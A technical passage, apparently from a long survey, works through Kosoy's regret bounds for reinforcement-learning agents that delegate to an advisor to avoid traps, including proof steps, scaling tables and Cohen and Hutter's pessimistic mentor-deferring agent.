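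The difference in value is small because the agent is safe. An action in A⁰ leaves the expected long-run value unchanged. If the current state has a long-run value of 0.6, the next state's long-run value is 0.6 on average, though it may be higher or lower. Optimal actions are also in A⁰, so both policies have the same expected long-run value when the interval ends. By the definition of t_M, their values at the agent's actual horizon then differ by at most 2t_M/H, or 2t_M in total reward.

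The interval-by-interval comparison can therefore leave out a loss of up to 2t_M rewards in each interval. About H/T intervals matter to the agent, so these losses add up to at most 2t_M/T on the normalised scale. Averaging over the hypotheses gives 2t̄/T. Kosoy had proved the same result in October 2017 with an unspecified constant in place of t_M.

Suppose that a wrong action leaves the agent without reward for ten rounds and then back where it was, and that the agent makes this mistake in the last round of every interval. The mistake doesn't lower any reward in that interval. In the next interval, the comparison policy starts in the same bad state and misses the same ten rewards, so the agent loses nothing relative to it there either. With T = 1,000, the agent loses 1 per cent of its rewards, and Proposition 2 allows for 2 per cent. The proof already counts mistakes in the middle of an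 interval, because they lower the rewards within it. Only the ends of intervals need the extra allowance, so it gets smaller as intervals get longer.

The proof uses the advisor's safety twice. The imaginary agent never drops the true hypothesis, so when it acts alone, it takes only actions that the real advisor might take. When it delegates, the real advisor acts, so the agent's behaviour stays within A⁰ in both cases. If the agent could enter the trap in the two-environment example, the long-run value would fall from 1 to 0, and the hidden loss at the end of that interval would be nearly all the remaining reward.

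### The cost of delegating

The remaining step is to bound the rewards that the agent misses within an interval. Kosoy does this by comparing three agents that enter the interval in the same state with the same beliefs. An ideal agent knows the truth, takes long-run optimal actions and never delegates. A lucky agent happens to draw the true hypothesis but doesn't know it. It intends to take the same actions as the ideal agent, but it still checks them and delegates if they fail. The ordinary agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs. The difference in reward between the ideal and lucky agents is the loss from delegating, and the difference between the lucky and ordinary agents is the loss from following a false hypothesis.

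The lucky agent and the ideal agent take the same actions until the lucky agent delegates. The advisor may then take an action that leads to a different state, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which the lucky agent loses all T rewards of the interval. The gap in that interval, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is therefore at most the probability that the lucky agent delegates at least once.

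The limit on delegations applies to the ordinary agent, so Kosoy has to relate the two. In the imaginary environment, the true hypothesis always has a probability of at least η when the ordinary agent draws. The ordinary agent is therefore lucky at least a fraction η of the time, which makes the lucky agent at most 1/η times as likely to delegate in a given interval. If ε is at most 1/|A|, the ordinary agent delegates at most e · ln N/(ηε) times on average. Adding up all intervals, and allowing T rewards for each one in which the lucky agent delegates, gives a total loss of at most

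e · T ln N/(η²ε)

rewards. Dividing by H gives the last term of the theorem, with 1/ε instead of 1/ε + |A|. One factor of 1/η comes from the limit on delegations and the other from the step from the ordinary to the lucky agent.

In the example with ten hypotheses, η = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the limit of about 63,000 delegations means that the lucky agent may delegate in up to about 63 million intervals. It could then lose up to about 63 billion rewards, or 6.3 per cent of a horizon of a trillion.

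The October 2017 proof has only one factor of 1/η here, because Kosoy applied the limit on delegations directly to the lucky agents. That limit covers the whole life of a single agent, but each interval has its own lucky agent, which behaves like the ordinary one until that interval begins. The sum takes one interval from each of infinitely many agents, so the limit doesn't apply to it. The 2019 paper includes the second factor of 1/η, which repairs this step.

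### The cost of following a false hypothesis

When the agent follows a false hypothesis, it may earn less than the lucky agent. But if its expected rewards depend on which hypothesis is true, the rewards it receives are evidence about which one is true. If its expected rewards are the same under every hypothesis, the agent may learn nothing from its rewards, but it does as well on average as the lucky agent.

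Proposition 5 makes this precise. Let D be the expected reward of the lucky agent in an interval minus that of the ordinary agent, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the agent's current beliefs about the truth. If every surviving hypothesis has a probability of at least η, the expected information gain from the interval is at least

2ηD².

For the proof, let u(k, j) be the expected reward in the interval when hypothesis k is true and the agent follows hypothesis j. Let ū(j) be the average of u(k, j) over k, weighted by the agent's beliefs, which is the reward the agent should expect when it follows j. The argument has four steps:

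1. The agent draws j at random from its own beliefs, so the draw says nothing about the truth, and the information has to come from the rewards. The gain is the average divergence between the distribution of rewards under the true hypothesis and the agent's forecast.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two means. The gain is therefore at least the average of 2(u(k, j) − ū(j))² over k and j.
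3. Kosoy keeps only the cases in which k = j, where the agent has drawn the truth by chance. For each j, this has a probability of at least η, so the gain is at least 2η times the average of (u(j, j) − ū(j))² over j.
4. The average of a square is at least the square of the average. On average, u(j, j) is the reward of the lucky agent and ū(j) that of the ordinary one, so the average difference is D.

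The last step works because the true hypothesis and the drawn one have the same probability distribution given what the agent has seen. This property defines posterior sampling and requires the agent's beliefs to be correct probabilities. Kosoy therefore proves the result for the imaginary agent.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable and the agent has two safe options. Under each hypothesis, one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the hypotheses disagree about which is which. The lucky agent gets 1 and the ordinary agent gets 1/2 on average, so D = 1/2. With 1/2 in place of η, the proposition guarantees a gain of at least 0.25. The actual gain is 0.69, because a single reward shows which hypothesis is true.

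Kosoy acknowledges in a later essay, *Entropic Regret I*, that Russo and Van Roy had already used this kind of argument, which Kosoy did not know at the time. Kosoy also reports knowing of no earlier work that applied the technique to reinforcement learning beyond bandits.

The agent can gain at most ln N in information over its life, which limits how much it can lose by following false hypotheses. But a tenth of the loss can yield as little as a hundredth of the information, so the limit is weakest against small losses that persist for a long time. In the example, ln N is 2.3 and the horizon contains about a billion intervals of 1,000 rounds. If the agent loses every reward in an interval, it gains at least 0.002 in information, so this can happen at most about 1,150 times, for a total loss of just over a million rewards. If it loses only a thousandth of the rewards in each interval, the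 guaranteed gain is two billionths, so it could lose one reward per interval throughout the horizon, or about a billion in total.

The worst case is an equal loss in every interval. Each interval then brings in a share T/H of the available information, and Proposition 5 limits the normalised loss to

√(T ln N/(2ηH)).

Kosoy proves this for any pattern of losses, again using the fact that the average of a square is at least the square of the average. In the example, the limit is about 0.001. The worst case requires a list of hypotheses whose predicted rewards differ by only about one part in a thousand. Theorem 1 has to allow for such lists because its constant C is the same for all problems.

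### Adding up the costs

The real agent's risk of dropping the true hypothesis, which is at most η(N − 1), adds at most the same amount to the average regret. For ε up to 1/|A|, the average regret is therefore at most

η(N − 1) + 2t̄/T + √(T ln N/(2ηH)) + e · T ln N/(η²εH).

None of the numerical factors exceeds e, so C = e is large enough for this bound too. In the example, the four terms add up to about 0.093, compared with 0.054 without the constants.

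To see how the bound depends on the horizon H, let α = 1/H, η = α^x and T = α^(−y), with the list of hypotheses fixed. A larger x means a lower threshold, and a larger y means longer intervals. Each term in the bound is then a power of α. Since α is small, the term with the smallest exponent is the largest and determines the rate.

| Cost | Size | Power of α | x = y = 1/5 | x = y = 1/4 | x = y = 1/3 |
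|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the truth | η | x | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ends of intervals | 1/T | y | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| False hypotheses | √(αT/η) | (1 − x − y)/2 | 3/10 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Delegating | αT/η² | 1 − 2x − y | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0 |

With x = y = 1/4, all four contributions to regret shrink at the same rate. Normalised regret is then of order α^(1/4), and total regret of order H^(3/4). With x = y = 1/5, the agent drops hypotheses too readily and its intervals are too short. With x = y = 1/3, the contribution from delegating doesn't shrink as the horizon grows.

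No other choice of x and y does better. The power for dropping the truth, the power for the ends of intervals and twice the power for false hypotheses add up to

x + y + (1 − x − y) = 1,

so these three powers cannot all be above 1/4. Similarly, twice the power for dropping the truth, the power for the ends of intervals and the power for delegating add up to

2x + y + (1 − 2x − y) = 1,

which leads to the same limit.

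### What a better proof would have to improve

These two sums show that the term for false hypotheses and the term for delegating each hold the exponent at 1/4, regardless of the other. In the October 2017 proof, the term for delegating has only one factor of 1/η and so a power of 1/2 at the same settings, but Kosoy still obtained an exponent of 1/4 because of the term for false hypotheses. A better proof has to reduce both of these terms, or else reduce the term for dropping the truth or the term for the ends of intervals, which appear in both sums.

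Both can be reduced with standard tools or ones already in the proof, although the 2019 paper reduces neither. The proof overestimates the loss from delegating because it allows a loss of T rewards for any interval in which the lucky agent delegates even once. The advisor's action is in A⁰, so by the reasoning behind Proposition 2 it loses at most 2t_M + 1 rewards in the long run. Ending the interval in a different state can hide a further loss of 2t_M. The proof could therefore allow 4t_M + 1 rewards per delegation instead of T, or 41 instead of 1,000 if t_M is 10. The power for delegating would rise from 1 − 2x − y to 1 − 2x.

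The cost of false hypotheses contains η because of the third step in the proof of Proposition 5, which replaces the probability of each hypothesis with the smallest one allowed. But an improbable hypothesis does little damage, since the agent rarely draws it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality takes this into account. It implies that the square of a sum of N numbers is at most N times the sum of their squares. Let p(j) be the probability of hypothesis j, and apply the inequality to the N numbers p(j) · (u(j, j) − ū(j)), which add up to D. The guaranteed gain is then

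2D²/N

instead of 2ηD². This is always better, because η is below 1/N, and it doesn't get worse as the designer lowers η for longer horizons. The power for false hypotheses becomes (1 − y)/2.

With both changes, all four powers are 1/3 when x = y = 1/3, and total regret is of order H^(2/3) instead of H^(3/4). But the agent may have to delegate more often, because the limit on delegations is proportional to 1/η and would grow as H^(1/3) instead of H^(1/4).

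The factor 1/N cannot be removed from the guaranteed gain in the same way. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes an environment in which the agent types a binary password into a terminal, one digit at a time. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and it earns rewards only after entering the right one. With ten digits, there are 1,024 hypotheses and the entropy is only 6.9. But while all the passwords are equally probable, an agent that spends a long interval typing one of them loses nearly all the rewards that an agent that guessed correctly would earn, and its expected information gain is less than 0.008. The improved version of Proposition 5 guarantees a gain of about 0.002. Kosoy uses the example to argue that regret in general environments cannot depend only on how much there is to learn and how far apart the states are. An agent may need on the order of 2ⁿ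 attempts to learn n digits.

The ends of intervals limit the bound even in environments without traps. According to *Dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy's entropy method gave a normalised regret of order α^(1/2) for deterministic environments in which the agent returns to a starting state after each interval, but only α^(1/3) without such resets. The difference can be seen from the table. Without traps, the agent doesn't need to delegate or drop hypotheses, so with the improved gain only the ends of intervals and false hypotheses matter. Their powers, y and (1 − y)/2, are equal at y = 1/3. With resets, it doesn't matter where the agent is when an interval ends, so the intervals can stay short and the power for false hypotheses is 1/2. When Kosoy tried to extend these bounds to random environments, using finer measures of the hypothesis class than N, the exponents were even lower.

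Kosoy therefore turned to a technique by Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy that doesn't measure entropy, and obtained a regret bound of order α^(1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, for random environments without traps or resets. Since the drawn hypothesis and the true one have the same distribution, regret equals, on average, the amount by which the drawn hypothesis overestimates the value of its own policy. This overestimate must come from wrong predictions of the next state. The agent can compare each candidate with the transitions it has seen, and a measure of the hypothesis class's complexity limits how often the candidates that still fit the data can disagree substantially about the next transition.

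Kosoy's stated goal was to extend this to delegation. One difficulty is that the result assumes every state has the same long-run value. Under the weaker condition that every action is in A⁰, an action may lead to a better or a worse state as long as the average value is unchanged. Kosoy expected the stronger assumption about environments to become a stronger requirement on the advisor, who might then also have to avoid such gambles.

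The regret from delegating would also have to fall further. Even if a proof removed all the regret from false hypotheses and from the ends of intervals, the regret from discarding the true hypothesis and from delegating would remain, with powers x and at most 1 − 2x respectively. These are equal at x = 1/3, so the total regret would still be of order H^(2/3). To reach the square root of H, a proof that keeps the discard threshold would have to remove one of the two factors of 1/η from the regret from delegating. The powers would then be x and 1 − x, which are equal at x = 1/2.

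## How the bounds scale with horizon, number of hypotheses and advisor quality

Theorem 1 leaves the designer to choose the discard threshold η and the interval length T. Corollary 1 of Kosoy's paper makes that choice and turns the averages over hypotheses into guarantees for each one. Write q for 1/ε + |A|, which is large if the advisor rarely takes the best action or if there are many actions. Whichever of the N hypotheses is true, the normalised regret is then below

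C · N^(3/2) · (q(t̄ + 1) ln N / H)^(1/4),

and for every whole number K the probability of more than K delegations is at most

C · [N^(3/2) · (q(t̄ + 1) ln N / H)^(1/4) + N^(3/2) · (q ln N)^(3/4) · H^(1/4) / K].

C is again a constant that Kosoy does not specify. The first term of the delegation bound equals the regret bound. This term includes the risk that the agent has dropped the true hypothesis, so a larger K does not reduce it.

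The corollary has a condition on the horizon, which has to be at least

N² ln N · max(1/ε, |A|) / (t̄ + 1)³.

In effect, this condition keeps the interval length from falling below one round. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 1, it requires a horizon of at least 288. The regret bound does not fall below 1, the largest possible regret, until the horizon reaches about 55 million, even if C is only 1. For any list of hypotheses, if C is at least 1, every horizon that brings the regret bound below 1 also meets the condition. Theorem 1 still separately requires that long-run optimal actions be optimal for the agent's own γ.

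### The exponents

Apart from constants, the settings that give these bounds are

η = (q(t̄ + 1) ln N / (N²H))^(1/4) and T = ((t̄ + 1)³H / (qN² ln N))^(1/4).

The table shows how each quantity enters the bounds. For delegations, it covers only the term divided by K. The delegated share is the number of delegations divided by the horizon.

| Quantity | Normalised regret | Delegations | Delegated share |
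|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon H | H^(−1/4) | H^(1/4) | H^(−3/4) |
| Hypotheses N | N^(3/2) (ln N)^(1/4) | N^(3/2) (ln N)^(3/4) | N^(3/2) (ln N)^(3/4) |
| Advisor and actions, q = 1/ε + \|A\| | q^(1/4) | q^(3/4) | q^(3/4) |
| Recoverable-error cost t̄ | (t̄ + 1)^(1/4) | none | none |

The number of delegations grows with the horizon only because the designer lowers η for longer horizons. For a fixed η, Theorem 1 limits the total number of delegations over the agent's infinite life. A designer who wants fewer delegations can lower η more slowly. If η shrinks as H^(−x) for some x below 1/4, the number of delegations grows only as H^x, but normalised regret also shrinks only as H^(−x). Lowering η faster than H^(−1/4) makes both bounds worse.

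The 2017 theorem for an agent that cannot see its rewards has quite different exponents. The comparison below assumes that the agent's advisor has a β of order H, as a softmax advisor does.

| | 2017, rational advisor, rewards hidden | 2019, sane advisor, rewards visible |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised regret | H^(−1/3) | H^(−1/4) |
| Total regret | H^(2/3) | H^(3/4) |
| Delegations | H^(2/3) | H^(1/4) |
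| Delegated share | H^(−1/3) | H^(−3/4) |

At a horizon H of a trillion, ignoring every other factor, the 2017 agent's bounds are 0.0001 for regret and 100 million for delegations. The 2019 agent's are 0.001 and 1,000. The difference comes from how much information each delegation is guaranteed to provide. For the 2017 agent, which cannot see its rewards, this amount shrinks as H^(−2/3). For the 2019 agent it is proportional to η, which shrinks only as H^(−1/4).

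### How long the horizon has to be

Solving the regret bound for H gives the horizon at which the guarantee reaches a target r:

H = C⁴ · N⁶ ln N · q(t̄ + 1) / r⁴.

Halving the target regret multiplies the horizon by 16, and doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies it by more than 64. The illustration uses C = 1, which is not its true value, with two actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and a target regret of 0.1. The delegation column gives a number of delegations that the agent exceeds with probability at most 0.2, with each term of the bound contributing 0.1.

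| N | Horizon | Duration at one step per second | Delegations | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 4 months | 7,900 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 10 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,500 years | 3.3 million | 1 in 170,000 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 35 billion years | 6.6 billion | 1 in 170 million |

The required horizon is this long mostly because the guarantee must hold under every hypothesis. If an average regret of 0.1 across hypotheses is enough, the factor of N^6 falls to N^2, and the horizon is about 670,000 for two hypotheses, 55 million for ten and 11 billion for a hundred.

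Setting C to 1 makes the horizons look shorter than the proof allows. With the explicit numerical factors from the proof, the worst-case guarantee of 0.1 begins at a horizon of about 470 million for two hypotheses and about 7 × 10¹³ for ten. An agent may learn much sooner than this, as in the two-environment example, where it has learned everything after one round.

The delegated share at the required horizon is, with C = 1,

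r² / (N³(t̄ + 1)^(3/4)).

This is very small for any list of moderate length, and it does not depend on ε or the number of actions. A worse advisor increases the required number of delegations and the required horizon by the same factor.

### A worse advisor or a slower environment

In the example with two actions, if the advisor becomes ten times less likely to take the best action, so that ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the regret bound at a fixed horizon rises by a factor of 1.7 and the bound on delegations by a factor of 5. When 1/ε is much larger than the number of actions, the factors for a tenfold drop in ε approach 10^(1/4), about 1.8, for regret and 10^(3/4), about 5.6, for delegations.

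The power 3/4 is consistent with the earlier example, in which every cautious agent needs about 1/ε delegations. When ε falls and the horizon stays the same, the corollary's agent uses a higher η, so it runs a larger risk of dropping the true hypothesis. If the regret and the probability of failure are held fixed, the number of delegations is proportional to q, and therefore to 1/ε for small ε. This matches the example, so no algorithm can improve on this power of 1/ε for a fixed accuracy.

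A very good advisor improves the regret bound only slightly over a moderately good one. Because q includes the number of actions, raising ε from 0.5 to nearly 1 with two actions lowers q only from 4 to 3, and the bound by about 7 per cent. An agent that always delegated to an advisor with ε close to 1 would have almost no regret in a problem where each choice affects only the next reward. The corollary cannot reflect this, because its agent stops delegating as soon as an action passes the check.

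The bounds depend on the environment through t̄. In the earlier examples of Kosoy's mixing-time bound, the limit on t_M was 20 for λ = 0.9 and 200 for λ = 0.99. The required horizon is then about 10 times as long for λ = 0.9, and about 100 times as long for λ = 0.99, as in the table above, where t̄ = 1. At a fixed horizon, regret is only 1.8 times as high for λ = 0.9 and 3.2 times as high for λ = 0.99.

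The corollary uses the average of t_M over the hypotheses, so a single hypothesis with a large t_M has little effect on the regret bound. If 99 of 100 hypotheses have t_M = 1 and the last has t_M = 1,000, then t̄ is about 11 and the regret bound is only 1.6 times as large as it would be without the last one. The mixing-time bound on t_M can be far too high. In an environment where every state has the same reward, t_M is 0 however slowly the states mix, because no mistake reduces the reward.

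In the delegation bound, t̄ appears in the first term, which equals the regret bound, but not in the term divided by K. When recoverable errors cause large losses, the settings above use longer intervals and a higher η. The higher η slightly reduces the number of delegations, but Kosoy leaves this reduction out of the stated bound.

### Three versions of the price of a hypothesis

The first of Kosoy's three statements of the dependence on N, in February 2018, was a worst-case bound containing the fourth root of N⁵ times the sum of t_M + 1 over all hypotheses. That sum equals N(t̄ + 1), so the root contains N⁶(t̄ + 1), as in the 2019 corollary. The 2019 version mainly added an explicit bound on the number of delegations and a weaker condition on the horizon when t̄ is large.

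Between the two in substance stands *Improved regret bound for DRL*, a short follow-up to the February bound. Its theorem limits the average regret to a constant times

N^(1/2) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (t̄ + 1)^(1/3) · (q/H)^(1/4).

Kosoy describes this as a better dependence on N than in the previous bound, but a worse dependence on t̄. Kosoy adds that a single algorithm can achieve whichever bound is better for a given problem, since the two differ only in the choice of η and T.

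The N^(3/2) in the February bound and the N^(1/2) in the follow-up's can't be compared directly, because the first is a worst case and the second is an average. The last step of the February proof multiplies an average by N to get the worst case. The table gives all three bounds in both forms, omitting the common factor (q/H)^(1/4).

| Version | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | N^(1/2) (ln N)^(1/4) (t̄ + 1)^(1/4) | N^(3/2) (ln N)^(1/4) (t̄ + 1)^(1/4) |
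| Follow-up | N^(1/2) (ln N)^(1/3) (t̄ + 1)^(1/3) | N^(3/2) (ln N)^(1/3) (t̄ + 1)^(1/3) |
| 2019 paper | N^(1/2) (ln N)^(1/4) (t̄ + 1)^(1/4) | N^(3/2) (ln N)^(1/4) (t̄ + 1)^(1/4) |

When the two bounds are written in the same form, they have the same power of N, but the follow-up's bound is slightly worse in both other factors. With a hundred hypotheses and t̄ = 9, it is about 1.4 times the February bound. So, apart from constants, it makes no difference which one is used.

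The follow-up reduces the regret from following false hypotheses, but this makes no difference because that was already the smallest of the four terms. The reduction comes from Russo and Van Roy's better limit on information gain, which has 2/N in place of 2η and is the same limit that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gave earlier. With a hundred hypotheses and the horizon of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ from the table, following false hypotheses adds about 0.00003 to the average regret, while dropping the true hypothesis, the ends of intervals and delegating each add about 0.001.

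Those three terms alone fix the power of N. Multiply the term for the ends of intervals by the term for delegating and by the square of the term for dropping the truth. With t̄ + 1 in place of t̄, the product is

(ηN)² · ((t̄ + 1)/T) · (qT ln N / (η²H)) = N² · q(t̄ + 1) ln N / H.

η and T cancel in this product, so however the designer chooses them, the largest of the three terms is at least the product's fourth root, which is the February bound. Improving the power of N requires a smaller regret term for dropping the true hypothesis, for the ends of intervals or for delegating. The better information limit helps only when combined with such a change. Combining it with the tighter account of delegation losses sketched earlier, for example, brings total regret down to order H^(2/3).

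### Are the exponents tight?

Kosoy's paper gives no lower bound on regret for agents with an advisor, but lower bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning still apply because it is a special case of this setting. If no action is irreversible and the advisor picks actions at random, the advisor is sane but useless, and the agent has to learn as it would alone.

Suppose each of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 about half the time and to a state with reward 0 otherwise. Under one hypothesis, action a succeeds with probability 1/2 + d and action b with probability 1/2. Under the other, a and b are swapped. If d is 1/(2√H), H rounds of observation are too few to tell the hypotheses apart reliably. By Pinsker's inequality, any agent takes the worse action at least about a quarter of the time throughout the first H rounds, averaged over the two hypotheses, and so loses at least about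 0.08 · √H rewards. At a horizon of a million, that is about 80 rewards, while the average regret bound for this problem, with C = 1, allows a loss of about 64,000.

Any bound on total regret that, like Kosoy's, holds uniformly over all lists with given N, ε, |A| and t̄ must therefore have an exponent of H of at least 1/2. Theorem 1 gives an exponent of 3/4. Ordinary reinforcement learning has long had the same lower limit of 1/2. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) cites a lower bound of order √(LSAT) for episodic learning, where L is the time horizon, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of rounds played. Its algorithm comes within a factor of √L of that bound.

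Exponents of 3/4 have come from the analysis rather than the algorithm before. Politex is an algorithm for undiscounted problems in which approximate value functions guide the agent. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* analyzes the same algorithm more sharply and lowers its regret bound from order T^(3/4) to order √T under nearly identical assumptions. This does not prove that the same is possible for the delegating agent, whose discard threshold adds regret that Politex does not have.

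A √T regret bound for a discounted problem does not imply a √H bound, because the number of rounds T and the horizon H enter it separately. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) gives a near-optimal bound for a class of discounted MDPs whose transition probabilities are mixtures of known components. Its largest term in H is √(H⁴T), up to a factor for the number of actions. Kosoy's regret covers essentially one horizon's worth of rewards from the starting state. Setting T equal to H in the other bound gives H^(5/2), which is more than the total reward available, so that bound becomes informative only after the agent has run for many horizons.

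Regret of order √T is not always achievable either. Chandrasekaran and Tewari's *Learning in Online MDPs* cites a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for communicating environments where the rewards may change over time and the learner sees only the rewards it receives, even when transitions are deterministic. This bound does not apply to Kosoy's agent, because the agent knows its reward function and that function never changes. Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* proves regret bounds that grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, and corresponding lower bounds. In such results the environment stays fixed as the number of steps grows, so the gap between the best policy and the next best does not shrink. In the example above, the gap d shrinks as the horizon grows, which is why the agent's loss is of order √H.

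The exponent of N also has a lower limit. An example is an environment where the agent has to type an unknown password of n binary digits, so that N = 2ⁿ, and the advisor types at random. The agent can do no better than try the passwords one after another. Over nN rounds, just enough to try them all, its normalised regret is about 0.37. Since ln N, t̄ and q are all of order n or smaller, a bound proportional to H^(−1/4) must grow at least as fast as N^(1/4), up to powers of ln N, to hold here. The average bound grows as N^(1/2) and the worst-case bound as N^(3/2), so there is room for improvement in both, and more in the worst case.

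Even without traps, theorists have not fully settled how much a large model class increases regret. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) describes a general theory of decision making whose upper and lower regret bounds differed by an amount that grew with the size of the model class. Later work used the class of value functions instead, which can be much smaller, but its exploration method was known to work only when the environment has fixed probabilities.

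### Replacing the count of hypotheses

Kosoy thought that N, the number of hypotheses, was the wrong measure. *Entropic Regret I* (2018) contrasts the delegation bound, which assumes a finite list of hypotheses, with the usual practice in reinforcement learning theory of allowing every possible table of transition probabilities on a fixed set of states. A finite list seemed too restrictive to Kosoy, though extending it to a countable one is fairly simple. Allowing every table seemed too coarse, because a generally intelligent agent should notice patterns and prefer simple explanations.

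Entropy reflects a preference for simpler hypotheses. Suppose an agent has an infinite list of hypotheses, ordered from simplest to most complex, and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The number of hypotheses, N, is infinite, but the entropy is only 1.39 nats, the same as for four equally probable hypotheses.

Entropy alone is not enough, as the password example shows, so Kosoy adds a second quantity, the prediction dimension. It is defined using a series of questions of the form "what happens if the agent takes this action in this state?", each with a recorded answer. A question counts if two hypotheses agree with all the earlier answers but disagree about this one, and the prediction dimension is the largest possible number of questions that count. It is less than N and at most the number of states times the number of actions. For the ten-digit password, with 1,024 hypotheses,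 it is 1,023, because trying a wrong password rules out only that password.

The prediction dimension can be very small in structured environments. Kosoy's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours and the agent's action, with the same rule for every cell. With two cell states, three neighbours (counting the cell itself) and two actions, the dimension is at most 2³ · (2 + 1) = 24. A ring of 100 cells has about 10³⁰ states, but the dimension doesn't depend on the number of cells.

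For deterministic environments without traps, posterior sampling then has an average regret of order

(t̄ · D · S / H)^(1/3),

where D is the prediction dimension and S the entropy of the initial beliefs. For N equally probable hypotheses, S is ln N and D may be as large as N − 1, so in the worst case the bound contains N ln N again. For the ring of cells, the bound depends on the 24 and on the entropy, and the number of states does not matter. Kosoy expected the extension to random environments to give a somewhat weaker bound.

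That extension proved weak enough that Kosoy changed methods in *Dimensional regret without resets*. This time the average regret is of order

τ · D_loc · √(D_RVO · (D_MB + 1) · ln H / H),

where τ is the largest bias span of any hypothesis. The other three quantities measure the hypothesis class:

- D_RVO is a version of the prediction dimension for probabilities, in which two hypotheses disagree only if their predictions differ by more than a tolerance.
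- D_MB measures how quickly the number of hypotheses needed to approximate the whole class grows as the approximation becomes finer. It is 0 for a finite list.
- D_loc is the largest number of linearly independent predictions that the hypotheses make about any one state and action.

At a horizon of a million, √(ln H / H) is about 0.004, compared with 0.03 for H^(−1/4). But the bound may scale worse with the number of hypotheses. For a finite list, D_loc is at most N and D_RVO at most N(N − 1)/2, so for an unstructured list the bound could grow as N², compared with N^(1/2) for the average bound with delegation. Kosoy did not know whether the quadratic limit on D_RVO could be improved. The bound also does not improve when the initial beliefs favour a few simple hypotheses, a drawback Kosoy considered less important than the dependence on the horizon. It holds only in the limit of long horizons,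 though Kosoy says a convoluted version exists for fixed γ.

Cellular automata are a difficult case for this bound, although the entropy method handled them well. If every cell changes at random in each round, the number of independent predictions about the next state grows exponentially with the number of cells. In July 2019, Kosoy noted that this can be avoided by replacing each round with a series of shorter ones, in each of which a single cell changes. The new environment is equivalent to the old one, but each prediction concerns only one cell.

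Kosoy meant both results as steps towards delegation, and the half of the proof that bounds the number of delegations would need little change, because its entropy argument works for any initial beliefs. With the infinite list above, the expected number of delegations is at most e · 1.39/(ηε) for small ε, instead of e · ln N/(ηε). The probability that a given hypothesis is true and the agent drops it is at most η, and also at most the hypothesis's initial probability. With η = 0.001, the total risk of dropping the true hypothesis from the infinite list is therefore at most about 1.1 per cent, the same as for a uniform list of twelve.

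The regret half is harder. Both essays assume that the environment has no traps. A delegating agent also loses rewards when it delegates, and its beliefs are unreliable after it has dropped the true hypothesis. Up to the 2019 paper, Kosoy had not proved a version of either bound with delegation. The 2019 paper states its results in terms of N and leaves bounds in terms of the number of states and actions to future work.

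## 2020 to 2021: Bayesian agents that ask a mentor less and less

Kosoy's proofs with a sane advisor assume environments with a fixed, finite number of states. Michael Cohen, whose comment had questioned the October 2017 theorem, worked with Marcus Hutter on agents for a much wider range of environments, in which the next observation may depend on everything that has happened. Two of their papers let the agent hand an action to a mentor, who plays the role of Kosoy's advisor, and prove that the agent does so less and less. In exchange, they give up regret rates against the best possible policy and compare the agent with its mentor instead.

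### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a reinforcement learner a countable list of world-models and a separate countable list of mentor-models. It starts with a positive probability for each and updates by Bayes' rule. The discount factor stays fixed, and values lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent does the following:

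1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they cover more than a fixed share p of its beliefs, for example 95 per cent. (The paper writes β for p.)
2. It finds the policy with the highest value in the worst of these world-models. Call this worst-case value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the value X of acting like that mentor in that world.
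4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it defers to the mentor. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 2.

For example, if the sampled mentor would do better than the worst-case plan by 0.3, the agent has a 15 per cent chance of deferring. Because Z can be arbitrarily close to 0, this chance is above zero whenever the sampled mentor has any advantage.

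In the two-environment example, where one of two actions is fatal, an agent with p = 0.95 considers both environments. Each action brings a reward of 0 forever in one of them, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent defers. If the mentor takes a and the agent then receives a reward of 1, the agent rules out the environment in which a is fatal, and Y rises to 1. Since X cannot exceed 1, the agent never defers again. Kosoy's agent also delegates once, but it learns which action is fatal from the advisor's choice of a. The pessimistic agent keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns this only from the reward that follows.

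### Limits without rates

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy from the agent's current position is at least that of the mentor's policy in the limit, and the probability of deferring goes to 0. Both results require that the true world-model and the true mentor-model be on the agent's lists, and that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive number. The reward condition ensures that Y is 0 only finitely often.

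The proof assumes, for contradiction, that under some plausible pair of a mentor-model and a world-model, the value of following the mentor stays clearly above that of the pessimistic policy. The agent would then defer repeatedly, sometimes for many rounds in a row, and observe the results of the mentor's actions. Its plausible world-models would converge on the same predictions of those results. The worst-case value of copying the mentor for a while would therefore approach its true value, and the pessimistic policy, which maximises worst-case value, would do at least as well.

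Neither result gives a rate of convergence. The share of rounds in which the agent defers must go to 0, but the total number of deferrals may be infinite. The theorem would allow the agent to defer with probability 1/ln t in round t, for example, which is still 3.6 per cent after a trillion rounds. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite-time bounds but knew of none for agents' performance in general environments.

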